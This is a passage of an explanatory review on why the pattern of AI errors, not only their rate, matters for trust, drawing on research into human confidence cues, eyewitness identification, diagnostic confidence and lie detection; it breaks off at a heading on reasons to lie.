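# Error Structure and Error Rate as Grounds for Trusting AI Systems

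## The claim that the pattern of errors matters as well as their number

The error rate of a person or an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the share of outputs, such as answers, computer code or document summaries, that are wrong. Error structure is how those errors are distributed: the tasks on which they fall, the signs that accompany them, the direction in which they lean and whether they occur together. Two sources of work can have the same error rate but different error structures. Suppose one bookkeeper gets 2% of entries wrong, with all the errors in foreign-currency entries, while another gets 2% wrong throughout the ledger. An auditor who has only an afternoon, but knows about the foreign-currency problem, can find most of the first bookkeeper's errors and only a few of the second's.

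Developers usually compare AI systems by error rate. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that the rate is not enough, because human mistakes tend to be recognizable in ways that AI mistakes are not. Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, begin with the safeguards that institutions already have against human mistakes. Casinos rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes when they do one task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before an operation and count the instruments so that none is left inside the patient.

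Such safeguards work because human error is fairly regular. Schneier and Sanders observe that people go wrong at the edge of what they know, and that their mistakes cluster, so one slip in calculus makes another likely. People also make more mistakes when they are tired or distracted, and they tend to admit ignorance: someone who is bad at calculus will often answer a calculus question with "I don't know". By contrast, Schneier and Sanders reported that the AI models of early 2025 made errors at seemingly random times and on any subject. A model might be as likely to get calculus wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and it sounded as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. They argue that AI mistakes are distinguished by this "weirdness" rather than by their frequency or severity.

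The essay makes two claims, one about where errors occur and one about how they sound, and either can be true without the other. If a system failed only on tax law but sounded equally confident on every subject, the subject would be an excellent warning to a reader even though the wording gave none. The essay is also less absolute than its title, since it describes ways in which models resemble people. Small differences in phrasing can change a model's answers, as they can people's answers in opinion polls. Models seem to lose track of the middle of long documents, and perhaps people do too. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules are also used by swindlers on people.

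### Review, cues and trust

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. Developers train it on a very large body of text and then adjust it, partly by rewarding the answers that human evaluators prefer. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the prediction objective rewards coherence and plausibility ahead of factual truth. The objective doesn't require false sentences to read differently from true ones.

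Review is any examination an output gets before somebody acts on it, such as a lawyer looking up the cited cases or a programmer reading the suggested code. Review also happens while a system is being developed. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), oversight of AI training ultimately depends on human judgement, which suffers under time pressure. The errors that remain after review are the residual error, which is what matters to people affected by the results.

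A cue is anything a reviewer can observe and use to guess whether an output is wrong, such as a pause, a hedge or a known motive to mislead. A cue's validity is how strongly it is associated with error, and cue use is how strongly a reviewer's judgement depends on it. People can rely on a cue even when its validity is very low.

Trust also differs from reliance. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is behaviour, which here means acting on an output without fully checking it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure the two, also distinguishes the subjective perception from the observable act. Trust leads to reliance but does not fully determine it. Ibrahim, Collins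 and colleagues note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, so a hurried clerk may forward a summary that she does not much trust.

Lee and See add that trust replaces supervision where direct observation is impractical. In one of their examples, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

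### The argument in five steps

Schneier and Sanders do not lay their case out as premises and conclusions. Put that way, it runs as follows:

1. Human errors come with cues.
2. Reviewers use these cues to choose what to check.
3. AI errors lack the cues.
4. So, at equal error rates, more AI errors than human errors survive review.
5. So trust should depend on error structure as well as on error rate.

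Experienced mathematicians form an impression of a proof well before they have checked its individual steps. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, call what they respond to the proof's "smell". This cue has some validity for human proofs, because authors who lack sound intuition tend to leave enough superficial faults to make a reader suspicious, while those who have it tend to make fixable errors. But AI-generated proofs can look flawless and still rest on a blunder that a human mathematician would have unlearned early in training, such as the assertion that all odd numbers are prime. Klowden and Tao find this unsurprising, since developers build the models to produce text that looks as much as possible like a correct human proof.

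The organisers of First Proof ran into the same difficulty in early 2026, when they challenged AI companies to prove ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their own unreleased papers. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that OpenAI's model appeared to get five right and a Google DeepMind system six, but that sorting the good proofs from the bad was hard. Some of the bad ones had the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, remarked that nobody who knew what all the words meant would make such mistakes. Lauren Williams, another organiser, had earlier told Scientific American that a model comes up with a solution 90% of the time and sounds confident about it, which leaves little room for "I don't know". These are experts' impressions, and nobody counted how many equally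 serious human errors would have got past the same readers.

Each step could turn out to be false, and different evidence would show it.

The premise that human errors come with cues fails if people sound much the same when wrong as when right. In HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Clara Colombatto, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, lists tone of voice, facial expression and posture among the ways people convey confidence. But people can convey confidence and still be wrong, so hesitation would be a valid cue only if measurements showed that it is associated with error.

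Even if the association exists, reviewers might ignore it or attend to something else. One test would be to retype halting human answers as clean statements and see whether reviewers then catch fewer errors. If they catch as many, step 2 is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, gives reason to take that possibility seriously. It compared the features of an AI explanation that predict a correct answer with the features that predict whether people believe it. Understanding of the question and coherence of the reasoning, both as rated by a language model, predicted correctness with 76% and 72% accuracy, but people relied on surface signals, such as the presence of quotations. Even so, wrong AI advice misled the teams in only 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities to take correct advice.

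Step 3 is the most exposed of the five, because any observable feature that separates wrong AI outputs from right ones would count against it. The feature might be a stated level of confidence, or the subject of the question. Schneier and Sanders themselves suggest another when they discuss remedies. A person would not put up with answering the same question many times in slightly different wordings, but a machine can do it, and a reviewer can then compare the answers. If disagreement among them picks out errors as well as hesitation does in people, AI errors do have a cue, though somebody must pay to produce it. (Their other proposal is to train models towards more human-like mistakes, by penalising the unintelligible ones more heavily.)

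Recent work also casts some doubt on the idea that AI errors are random. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to visual puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule. For about half of the wrong answers they considered, from both humans and machines, they found a short program, a few edits away from the correct rule, that reproduces the answer exactly. Both people and models tended to oversimplify and to settle on rules that explained only part of the evidence. This counts against the "weirdness" of AI errors more than against the claim that they lack cues, because a familiar, human type of error gives no warning to a reviewer who does not already know the correct rule.

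The direct test of step 4 is to give the same reviewers equal numbers of human and AI errors, with the same time to review each, and count how many of each they miss. Step 4 could fail this test even if all three premises are true. Reviewers may be so bad at finding human errors that the cues hardly help, or they may compensate for the uninformative tone of AI text by reading it more closely. Step 5 is advice about what to trust, and it would be useless if differences in error rate were always large enough to outweigh any difference in structure. Some arithmetic helps show when they would be.

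### A worked example

Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are wrong. A reviewer has time to examine 200 of the items closely and recognises 90% of the errors among those 200.

Suppose the author is a person who hesitates over 80 of the 100 wrong items and 120 of the correct ones. Most of the items they hesitate over are correct, but 40% are wrong, compared with 2.5% of the rest. The reviewer examines only those 200 items and catches 72 of the 80 errors among them. That leaves 28 errors, including 20 in items the reviewer didn't examine.

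If the same 100 errors come without any cue, the reviewer can do no better than pick 200 items at random, which on average contain 20 errors. The reviewer catches 18 and leaves 82, nearly three times as many as before, although the error rate and the reviewer's skill and effort are the same.

Reviewing the answers that sound least sure can be worse than checking at random if errors sound more confident than correct answers. Suppose a reviewer, out of habit, examines the 200 least confident-sounding items, and only 10 of the 100 errors are among them. The reviewer catches 9 errors and leaves 91.

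| Case | Errors among the items examined | Caught | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 examined, author hesitates over most errors | 80 | 72 | 28 |
| 200 examined, no cue | 20 | 18 | 82 |
| 200 examined, errors look more confident | 10 | 9 | 91 |
| All 1,000 examined, with or without cues | 100 | 90 | 10 |

All four rows follow from one formula. Let *E* be the number of errors, *s* the share of them that fall among the examined items, and *d* the share of those that the reviewer recognises. Then

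residual error = *E* × (1 − *d* × *s*).

Under random checking, *s* is the fraction of items examined, here 0.2. Hesitation raises it to 0.8. The formula also shows how much lower the error rate must be to make up for the absence of cues. For the uncued system to leave 28 errors, *E* × 0.82 must equal 28, so *E* must be about 34. The system would therefore need an error rate of about 3.4% to leave as many errors as a hesitant human author with a rate of 10%.

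That figure shows how much a cue can help, but also that a low enough error rate can make up for having none. An uncued system with a 2% error rate would leave about 16 errors, far fewer than the human author. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes a similar view. It attributes mistakes to a lack of capability or information, so it treats making systems more capable as a major part of the remedy, alongside ordinary safety engineering. The example is compatible with that view. It implies only that comparing error rates can rank two systems wrongly when their error structures differ, so someone who replaces a hesitant author with a slightly more accurate uncued system may end up with more errors.

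In an experiment that supports the same conclusion, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019, *Beyond Accuracy*) had online workers judge whether objects on a simulated assembly line were defective, with advice from an imaginary AI system called Marvin. Workers could not learn the task itself, only when Marvin was wrong. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents, accepting bad advice cost 16, and overriding Marvin earned nothing, so accepting was worthwhile only when the chance of error was below one in five. Workers earned more when one simple description, such as "red and square", covered all of Marvin's errors than when it took two descriptions joined by "or". When errors were common inside the described region but also occurred occasionally outside it, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half and barely improved with practice. Bansal and colleagues conclude that equally accurate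 systems can give different team results, and that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy to make errors easier to predict.

The result supports step 5 but complicates step 3. Marvin never showed doubt, but workers learned to use the kind of object as a cue to when it would fail, so an AI system's errors can have a helpful structure without any sign of uncertainty. The workers did have an advantage that many reviewers lack, because they found out after every decision whether they had been right. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI error.

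### The assumption of limited checking

The example depends on the reviewer being short of time. If the reviewer can closely examine only 50 items, 82 errors remain in the hesitant author's work and about 95 in the uncued system's. This gap is modest because so little gets checked. The gap is widest, at 54 errors, when the reviewer has just enough time for the 200 hesitant items. With 500 examinations (all the hesitant items, then 300 of the others at random), 21 errors remain in the hesitant author's work and 55 in the uncued system's. With 1,000, the reviewer checks everything and doesn't need cues about where to look, so 10 errors remain in either case.

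This holds only if *d* is 90% for both kinds of error. If AI errors are harder to recognise even on close reading, checking everything would not fully close the gap. At a recognition rate of 60%, for instance, 40 out of 100 errors would remain.

Ordinary users apparently don't often check AI answers fully. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from an AI assistant. The user visibly questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of them and simply went on in the rest. The records don't show what users looked up elsewhere, so the true share of answers that got some checking may be higher. But the study also counts asking "Are you sure?" as checking, which is much less than close examination. Ibrahim and colleagues give a general reason for the lack of checking, which is that people may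 rely on the model's output without verifying it when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

Experts also limit how much they check. Klowden and Tao write that papers in some fields of mathematics now routinely run past a hundred pages, and that referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is important. Mathematicians therefore rely even more on "smell", their informal sense of whether a proof is sound.

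Mathematics also has something close to complete checking. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that verifies every step of an argument written in a precise formal language. The result doesn't depend on how confident the proof sounds or who wrote it. A human reader still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. Klowden and Tao illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. The theorem assumes that natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version lets them start at 0, an AI system can produce a fully verified proof that the theorem is false.

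## Hesitation and confidence as signs of human error

Hesitation is a sign of doubt, which is only sometimes a sign of error. A pause helps a reviewer only if the person who is wrong feels unsure and shows it, and the reviewer notices the doubt and interprets it correctly. Psychologists have mostly studied these conditions separately, and how well they hold varies widely between settings.

### How doubt shows in speech

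Much of the research follows a procedure that the psychologist Hart devised in 1965. People answer general-knowledge questions aloud. They then return to each question and rate how sure they are that they would recognise the right answer in a list. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing. Finally they take a multiple-choice test, which shows whether the feeling was justified. Smith and Clark used this procedure in 1993 to study how people answer questions. *How Children and Adults Produce and Perceive Uncertainty in Audiovisual Speech* (Krahmer and Swerts, 2005) reports that unsure speakers in Smith and Clark's study took longer to answer, used fillers such as "uh" and "um", let their intonation rise and added hedges such as "I guess".

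Krahmer and Swerts repeated the experiment on film with 20 adults, who answered 40 questions, and 21 children aged seven or eight, who answered 30. A screen hid the experimenter so speakers could not look for hints about whether they were right. Unsure adults again delayed and used fillers, and also moved their eyebrows and pulled "funny faces". The children showed their uncertainty less, and people who watched the recordings judged it less accurately.

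The usual explanation is that people answering a question search their memory and monitor how the search is going. If an answer comes up at once, they give it. If little comes up, they have to keep searching or decide whether to risk a guess, and they use fillers in the meantime. But people also hesitate for reasons that don't make what they say any less likely to be true. In *Trouble in Mind*, Barr mentions forgetting a word and needing time to plan a complex sentence.

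Clark and Fox Tree (2002) ask whether "uh" and "um" are symptoms of such trouble or signals by which speakers announce it. This matters to a reviewer because a speaker can choose to withhold a signal. Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, tested 40 people who had no listener to signal to. A made-up word flashed on a screen for 16 milliseconds before a pattern covered it. Participants said aloud which of two words they had seen, then rated their confidence. The loudness, length and intonation of their answers still varied with how sure they were and whether they were right, so at least some of the signs are involuntary. The signs are also faint, since a program using only these vocal features could tell right answers from wrong ones with an accuracy of up to 60%, which is low for a choice between two possibilities.

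### How other people interpret it

Brennan and Williams (1995), in *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, repeated Smith and Clark's study and played the recorded responses to listeners, who judged whether each speaker knew the answer. Long delays and rising intonation made listeners think that the speaker knew less, but a long delay before a non-answer such as "I don't know" made them think that the speaker knew more. This fits Singer and Tiede's finding that people search for longer when they feel that they know something.

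Brennan and Williams then edited the recordings so that responses came after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after the shorter pause, and a filler lowered the ratings more than silence did. This comes close to the test of step 2 with retyped answers. It shows that people use pauses as a cue, but not that they catch more errors as a result, since the listeners were rating speakers' knowledge and had no errors to find.

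People can also infer confidence from movement. In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) filmed two people who decided which of two images contained an odd patch and answered by putting a marble into one of two holes. Thirteen observers watched 390 clips of the hand movements and guessed how confident the person had been in each. The clips left out the time taken to decide, but the observers still used the speed of the hand. Their guesses distinguished right decisions from wrong ones better than chance, though less well than the two people's own confidence ratings.

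The observers seem to have compared the speed of the filmed movements with their own. Those who moved more slowly than the people on film tended to rate them as more confident than themselves, so the same movement may look hesitant to a quick colleague and normal to a slow one. Goupil and Aucouturier add that the relation between speed, confidence and accuracy changes from task to task, partly because people trade speed against accuracy. Response time is therefore most useful to a reviewer who has done the same work.

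Attention to confidence can also mislead. In seven experiments reported in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) had participants watch others make decisions and estimate how confident those people were. Participants judged faster decisions to be more confident, and the confidence they inferred, whether or not it was real, influenced how much they trusted an adviser and followed the advice. An adviser who answers quickly can therefore gain influence without being right more often. This gives speakers a reason to hide their doubts, especially because listeners judge certainty and honesty from much the same features of the voice, as Goupil, Ponsot and colleagues (2021) found in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*.

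### Eyewitnesses

The strongest evidence for step 1 comes from police lineups, in which a witness looks for the culprit among a suspect and several "fillers", people the police know are innocent. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, reanalysed experiments in which adults saw a staged crime and then a lineup. They argue that confidence is informative when the lineup follows good procedures. It should contain only one suspect, who does not stand out, and the officer running it should not know which person that is. The officer should warn the witness that the culprit may be absent, and should record the witness's confidence at the time of the identification.

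In 15 experiments with comparable scales, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were wrong 2.9% of the time, and those with 0–20% confidence were wrong 36.3% of the time. These rates are close to the 2.5% and 40% assumed for the hesitant author in the worked example, although many witnesses' confidence fell between these two ranges.

These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, since the police already know that such a choice is wrong. They also depend on the share of lineups that contain the culprit, which was half in most of the experiments. If only a quarter contained the culprit and witnesses behaved the same way, accuracy would be about 92% at high confidence and 37% at low confidence. Confidence would still be a useful cue, but a confident identification would be less reliable.

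Wixted and Wells show that a low correlation between eyewitness confidence and accuracy can be misleading. In three of the older experiments, the correlation averaged only 0.37, but accuracy rose from 61.4% at the lowest level of confidence to 97.0% at the highest. Those percentages are more useful than the correlation for deciding which identifications to doubt. Courts in several American states have come to treat confidence as nearly worthless, partly because studies reported low correlations.

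Confidence can easily become a less reliable sign of accuracy. When the innocent suspect resembled the culprit more than the fillers did, the accuracy of high-confidence identifications fell to between about 66% and 88%, depending on the experiment. Feedback such as "Good, you identified the suspect" raises confidence in a mistaken identification by about one standard deviation. It has less effect on witnesses who were right, so it narrows the gap in confidence between correct and mistaken witnesses. It also changes how confident witnesses remember having been.

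Jennifer Thompson, who had been raped, looked at police photographs for nearly five minutes before she said of Ronald Cotton, "I think this is the guy". After encouragement from the police, she identified him confidently at his trial in 1985, and he spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000 she wrote that she had been completely confident when she first picked him out. Her hesitation was a valid sign that she might be wrong, but it had disappeared by the time she testified to the jury.

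Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, accept that low initial confidence is a warning but think Wixted and others put too much weight on high confidence. They cite research in which people who were poor at recognising faces were only about 60% accurate when they were 100% confident. They also dispute the claim that the witnesses in wrongful convictions were typically unsure at first. Garrett had obtained the trial records of 161 people who were misidentified by witnesses and later exonerated by DNA evidence. In 34 of the cases, witnesses testified that they had been uncertain at first. But the police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four, so nobody knows how confident most of the other witnesses were at first.

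The Association for Psychological Science's *Eyewitness Confidence Can Predict Accuracy of Identifications, Researchers Find* describes a contrasting reply from Mickes, Clark and Gronlund. They argued that confidence can be informative even under imperfect procedures, and that a jury may learn more from it than from knowing how the police ran the lineup. Both replies are compatible with treating low confidence as a reason to check, but they differ on when it is safe to skip the check.

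### Doctors

Doctors' confidence seems to be a much weaker sign of error. When 118 American internists diagnosed written cases, they got 55.3% of the easier ones right and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. More confident doctors asked for fewer further tests, so those who were confident but wrong could be the least likely to seek a check.

Less experienced doctors show a milder version of this. In *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*, accuracy fell from 65% on easy cases to 40% on difficult ones, and confidence fell from 6.34 to 5.41. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports an average confidence of 7.21 on a case that 70% of participants got right and 6.33 on one that 35% got right.

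These experiments weaken step 1 less than they first appear to, because they compare easy cases with hard ones, whereas a reviewer wants to know whether a doctor is less sure of a wrong diagnosis than of a right one. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, an experiment with medical residents, found that average confidence accounted for only 3% of the variation in average accuracy. But this result compares residents with one another. The surer residents were not noticeably more accurate, so a reviewer would gain little by trusting them more. The same residents found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them, so they had some sense of the difficulty. However, they wanted to consult another resource only slightly more often in the cases they got wrong (68%) than in those they got right (59%), a difference small enough to be due to chance.

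Confidence was a better sign of error in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, a study of facial skin lesions. Participants were more often right when they were confident, and their high-confidence diagnoses were between 75.9% and 79.9% accurate at every level of experience. Even so, at least one in five confident diagnoses was wrong, and a reviewer who checked only the doubtful cases would have missed all of these errors.

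### Slips and mistakes

Some of the difference between settings comes from the type of error. A slip is a failure to do what one intended, as when a nurse reaches for the right drug but takes the vial next to it. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when a nurse gives the drug a doctor chose for a disease the patient doesn't have.

A slip produces a result the person didn't intend, which they may notice. This probably explains a pattern that Colombatto and Fleming describe. People are usually more confident about easier decisions, but among decisions they get wrong, they report lower confidence in the easier ones, presumably because they realise their mistake. The cue then comes after the action, when the person says "no, wait" or reaches back for the vial. A person who never notices a slip, such as swapping two digits in a column of figures, shows no doubt about it.

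When someone makes a mistake, their actions go to plan, so there is no mismatch to notice. To explain why the plan can feel right, Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposes that people cannot inspect their memory directly to see whether it holds the correct answer, so they judge by how much comes to mind when they search. Someone asked for the capital of Australia may immediately think of Sydney, with its harbour and opera house, and feel sure of the answer, although the capital is Canberra. This feeling is reliable only if what comes to mind is mostly correct. To test this, Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, classified questions by how readily they prompted an answer and how often that answer was right.

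Doctors can also make diagnostic errors without hesitating. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* cites a review that found cognitive factors in around 74% of diagnostic errors in internal medicine, and links overconfidence to "premature closure", in which a doctor stops considering alternatives too early. A doctor who has done this has little reason to hesitate. Hesitation is therefore a better sign of a gap in knowledge, when little comes to mind, than of a false belief, when a wrong answer comes to mind quickly.

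### Written work

A reviewer of a report or a computer program usually cannot see the author's face or how long each line took to write. Of the signs that Smith and Clark identified, only hedges can remain in writing, and an editor may cut them. The reviewer may therefore be unable to tell which sentences the author hesitated over.

Authors can also act on their doubts before anyone else sees the work. Suppose the hesitant author in the worked example rechecks the doubtful items first and corrects as many errors as the reviewer caught there. The reviewer then receives work that looks clean but contains 28 errors, and a random check of 200 items would catch about five. The author's doubt has lowered the error rate, but it no longer helps the reviewer decide where to look.

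Asking people how confident they are can preserve this sign of possible error. Police do this in lineups when they record a witness's confidence, and Arndorfer and Charman (2022) note in *Assessing the Effect of Eyewitness Identification Confidence Assessment Method* that recommendations have moved from the witness's own words towards scales. A manager could also ask analysts to mark the figures in a report that they are least sure of. Without such marks, a reviewer has to rely on cues other than hesitation, such as the author's known weak subjects or the superficial faults that make mathematicians suspicious of a proof.

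Steps 1 and 2 therefore hold well for a witness questioned promptly under a fair procedure, and fairly well for a colleague who is answering aloud and knows they have a gap in their knowledge. They hold poorly for hard diagnoses and for false beliefs in general. They have little direct support for finished documents, which are what most AI systems produce. The fair comparison for an AI-written report is an edited human report, which may show a reviewer hardly more doubt than the AI-written one does.

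## Motive and behaviour as signs of lying

A person who makes a mistake believes what they are saying, whereas a liar believes it is false and wants someone else to accept it. Suppose 50 crates arrive at a warehouse. One clerk misreads the delivery note and reports 40, while another counts 50, steals ten and reports 40. The error is the same, but the signs accompanying it may differ. The first clerk may hesitate if the note was hard to read. The second is in no doubt about the number, so any sign in this clerk's behaviour must come from nerves, guilt or the effort of keeping up a story. The second clerk also has a motive to lie, which a manager can know about without watching the clerk.

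Honest mistakes and lies can also differ in direction. A clerk who misreads notes will probably report too many crates about as often as too few, but a thief's false counts will all be too low.

### How often people detect lies

In a typical experiment, students lie or tell the truth about an opinion or an event, and other people try to judge which statements are lies. Usually half the statements are lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 studies in which 24,483 people with no training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. On average the judges were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements but only 47% of the lies, because people tend to believe what they hear.

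A reviewer with limited time would gain little from such judgements. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies and people judged them at the same rates, they would suspect 47 of the lies and 351 of the 900 true statements, or 398 in all. A random selection of 398 statements would contain about 40 lies, so watching the speakers would catch only about seven more. The hesitant author in the worked example was much more helpful, since 80 of the 200 doubtful items were errors.

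People who assess credibility for a living seem to be no better at it than anyone else (Hartwig and Bond, 2011, *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail*). American courts still rely on this kind of judgement. Bond and DePaulo quote model jury instructions to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

### Behaviour that accompanies lies

People might fail to detect lies because liars give few signs or because observers look for the wrong ones. In *Cues to deception* (2003), DePaulo and colleagues investigated the first possibility by pooling 1,338 estimates of 158 possible cues from 120 samples of speakers. Most cues had a weak or undetectable link to lying. Liars were somewhat tenser and less forthcoming than honest speakers, and their stories were less convincing and had fewer ordinary imperfections. The cues were stronger when speakers were hiding a transgression or were motivated to succeed,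 especially when their self-image was at stake rather than money.

*Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) gives the sizes of these differences. Lies were on average 0.30 standard deviations less detailed than true statements, one of the largest differences among cues studied at least ten times. If the amount of detail follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen lie would be less detailed than a randomly chosen true statement about 58% of the time. The average differences in smiling and in fillers such as "uh" were zero, and those in eye contact and in the delay before answering were almost zero. Hesitation can be a sign that someone lacks knowledge, but it is almost no evidence of whether they are lying.

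Even the small differences may be overestimates. Levine points out that estimates have shrunk as studies have accumulated. A 1981 analysis put the difference in vocal pitch between lies and truths at 2.26 standard deviations, and later ones put it at about 0.2. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show that small studies and selective publication of positive results could have greatly inflated many of the estimates.

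In 2014 Hartwig and Bond pooled 144 attempts to predict lying from several cues at once, and found that a formula fitted to the statements in each study would classify about 68% of them correctly. But Levine argues that the useful cues change from one set of speakers to the next, so a formula that works in one study is unlikely to work in another. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, three of four cues that earlier research had linked to lying were signs of honesty in the recordings they used. To rely on such cues, a reviewer would have to know in advance which ones apply to the speaker.

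### The lens model

Observers might still be making poor use of the few valid cues. Hartwig and Bond tested this with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed to describe how people judge things they cannot observe directly. A juror, for example, infers a lie from what the witness says and does. In the model, a cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its use is its correlation with the observers' judgements. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means that there is no consistent upward or downward relation.

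For detail, the validity is −0.20 and the use is −0.37. Both are negative because more detail goes with honesty and also makes people think that a speaker is honest. People therefore interpret this cue in the right direction but give it more weight than it deserves. Hartwig and Bond's figures for some other cues show how much the two can differ:

| Cue | Validity | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −0.20 | −0.37 |
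| Sounding uncertain | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| High vocal pitch | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Silent pauses | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| Fillers such as "uh" | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Eye contact | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Seeming competent | −0.02 | −0.59 |

Only three studies support the finding that how competent a speaker seems is a poor guide to whether they are lying. The figures for pauses and fillers rest on more evidence, and they suggest that people may think an honest speaker is lying when the speaker is trying to remember something.

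The lens model combines all the cues in one equation:

*r* = *G* × *Rₑ* × *Rₛ* + *C* × √(1 − *Rₑ*²) × √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

- *r* is the observers' accuracy, as a correlation between their judgements and whether the speakers were in fact lying.
- *Rₑ* measures how well the cues together predict lying. It is the correlation between actual lying and the best prediction that a statistical formula can make from the cues.
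- *Rₛ* measures how well a second formula can predict the observers' judgements from the same cues. It is low if observers use the cues inconsistently or respond to something else.
- *G* is the match between validity and use, or the correlation between the predictions of the two formulas. It is 1 if observers give the cues the right relative weights.
- *C* is the correlation between the errors of the two formulas. It is positive if, for example, observers pick up a valid cue that the researchers did not measure.

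Hartwig and Bond assumed that *C* was zero, which removes the second half of the equation. From earlier studies they estimated *r* at 0.21, *Rₑ* at 0.36 and *Rₛ* at 0.63. The match *G* must then be 0.21 ÷ (0.36 × 0.63), or about 0.93, which gives

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93.

If observers matched the cues perfectly, their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If they were also perfectly consistent, it would reach 0.36, the maximum possible with these cues. Better cues would help more. In other kinds of judgement studied with the lens model, *Rₑ* averages 0.80, and with cues that good the same observers would reach about 0.47. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people rarely use the wrong cues and fail mainly because valid ones are scarce.

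The figure of 0.93 is an inference, since no study had measured *C* for lie detection. Hartwig and Bond calculate that *G* would fall to between 0.73 and 0.86 if *C* were as large as it usually is for other judgements. But even at 0.73, a perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.27, so their main conclusion would stand. In the 25 samples they found where researchers had measured both the validity and the use of cues, the two correlated across cues at 0.72 on average, although individual samples ranged from −0.68 to 0.97.

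The claim that people "rarely use the wrong cues" refers to the cues that influence their judgements, which are not always the ones they say they use. In 51 of 58 countries, looking away was the sign of lying that people mentioned most often, yet eye contact influences their judgements less than most other cues do.

The lens model also helps explain why training improves accuracy so little. If observers already use roughly the right cues, they learn little from a list of valid ones. According to Levine, training raised average accuracy from 54% to 58% in one pooled analysis. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, people taught valid cues were hardly more accurate than people taught bogus ones (58% against 56%). Much of the apparent gain comes from greater suspicion, which leads people to catch more lies but does not make them better at recognising honest statements.

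### Serious lies and familiar people

One objection is that these experiments differ from ordinary life. The speakers are usually strangers to the observers, they have little to lose, and nobody can check their stories afterwards. A student who pretends to like a film has less reason to be nervous than an embezzler facing an auditor. The finding that cues are stronger in motivated liars supports this objection.

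Brennen and Magnussen (2020), in *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit*, reply that studies of serious lies have produced similar results. In recorded police interviews, suspects later confirmed to be guilty behaved much the same when they lied as when they told the truth. In all but one study of televised appeals by relatives of crime victims, observers did little better than chance at spotting the relatives who had committed the crime. At a simulated border crossing, people who looked for signs of nervousness did worse than chance at picking out smugglers. Brennen and Magnussen recommend that courts disregard such behaviour.

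High stakes can make honest people nervous too, as when police interview an innocent suspect. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed, and suggest that an honest speaker who worries about being believed may come to resemble the popular image of a liar.

The reply is weaker on the subject of strangers. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the speaker and the judge knew each other, so their 54% accuracy figure does not apply to a manager who has worked with someone for ten years. Hartwig and Bond mention a study of close relationships in which people could not reliably say which statements were lies but felt more suspicious while watching the lies. This is weak evidence that familiarity may help a little.

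Hartwig and Bond accept that most liars in the laboratory run no risk that anyone will challenge the details or disprove the story. People may well catch more lies in ordinary life than in experiments, but that could be because they have evidence rather than because they read behaviour better.

### Reasons to lie

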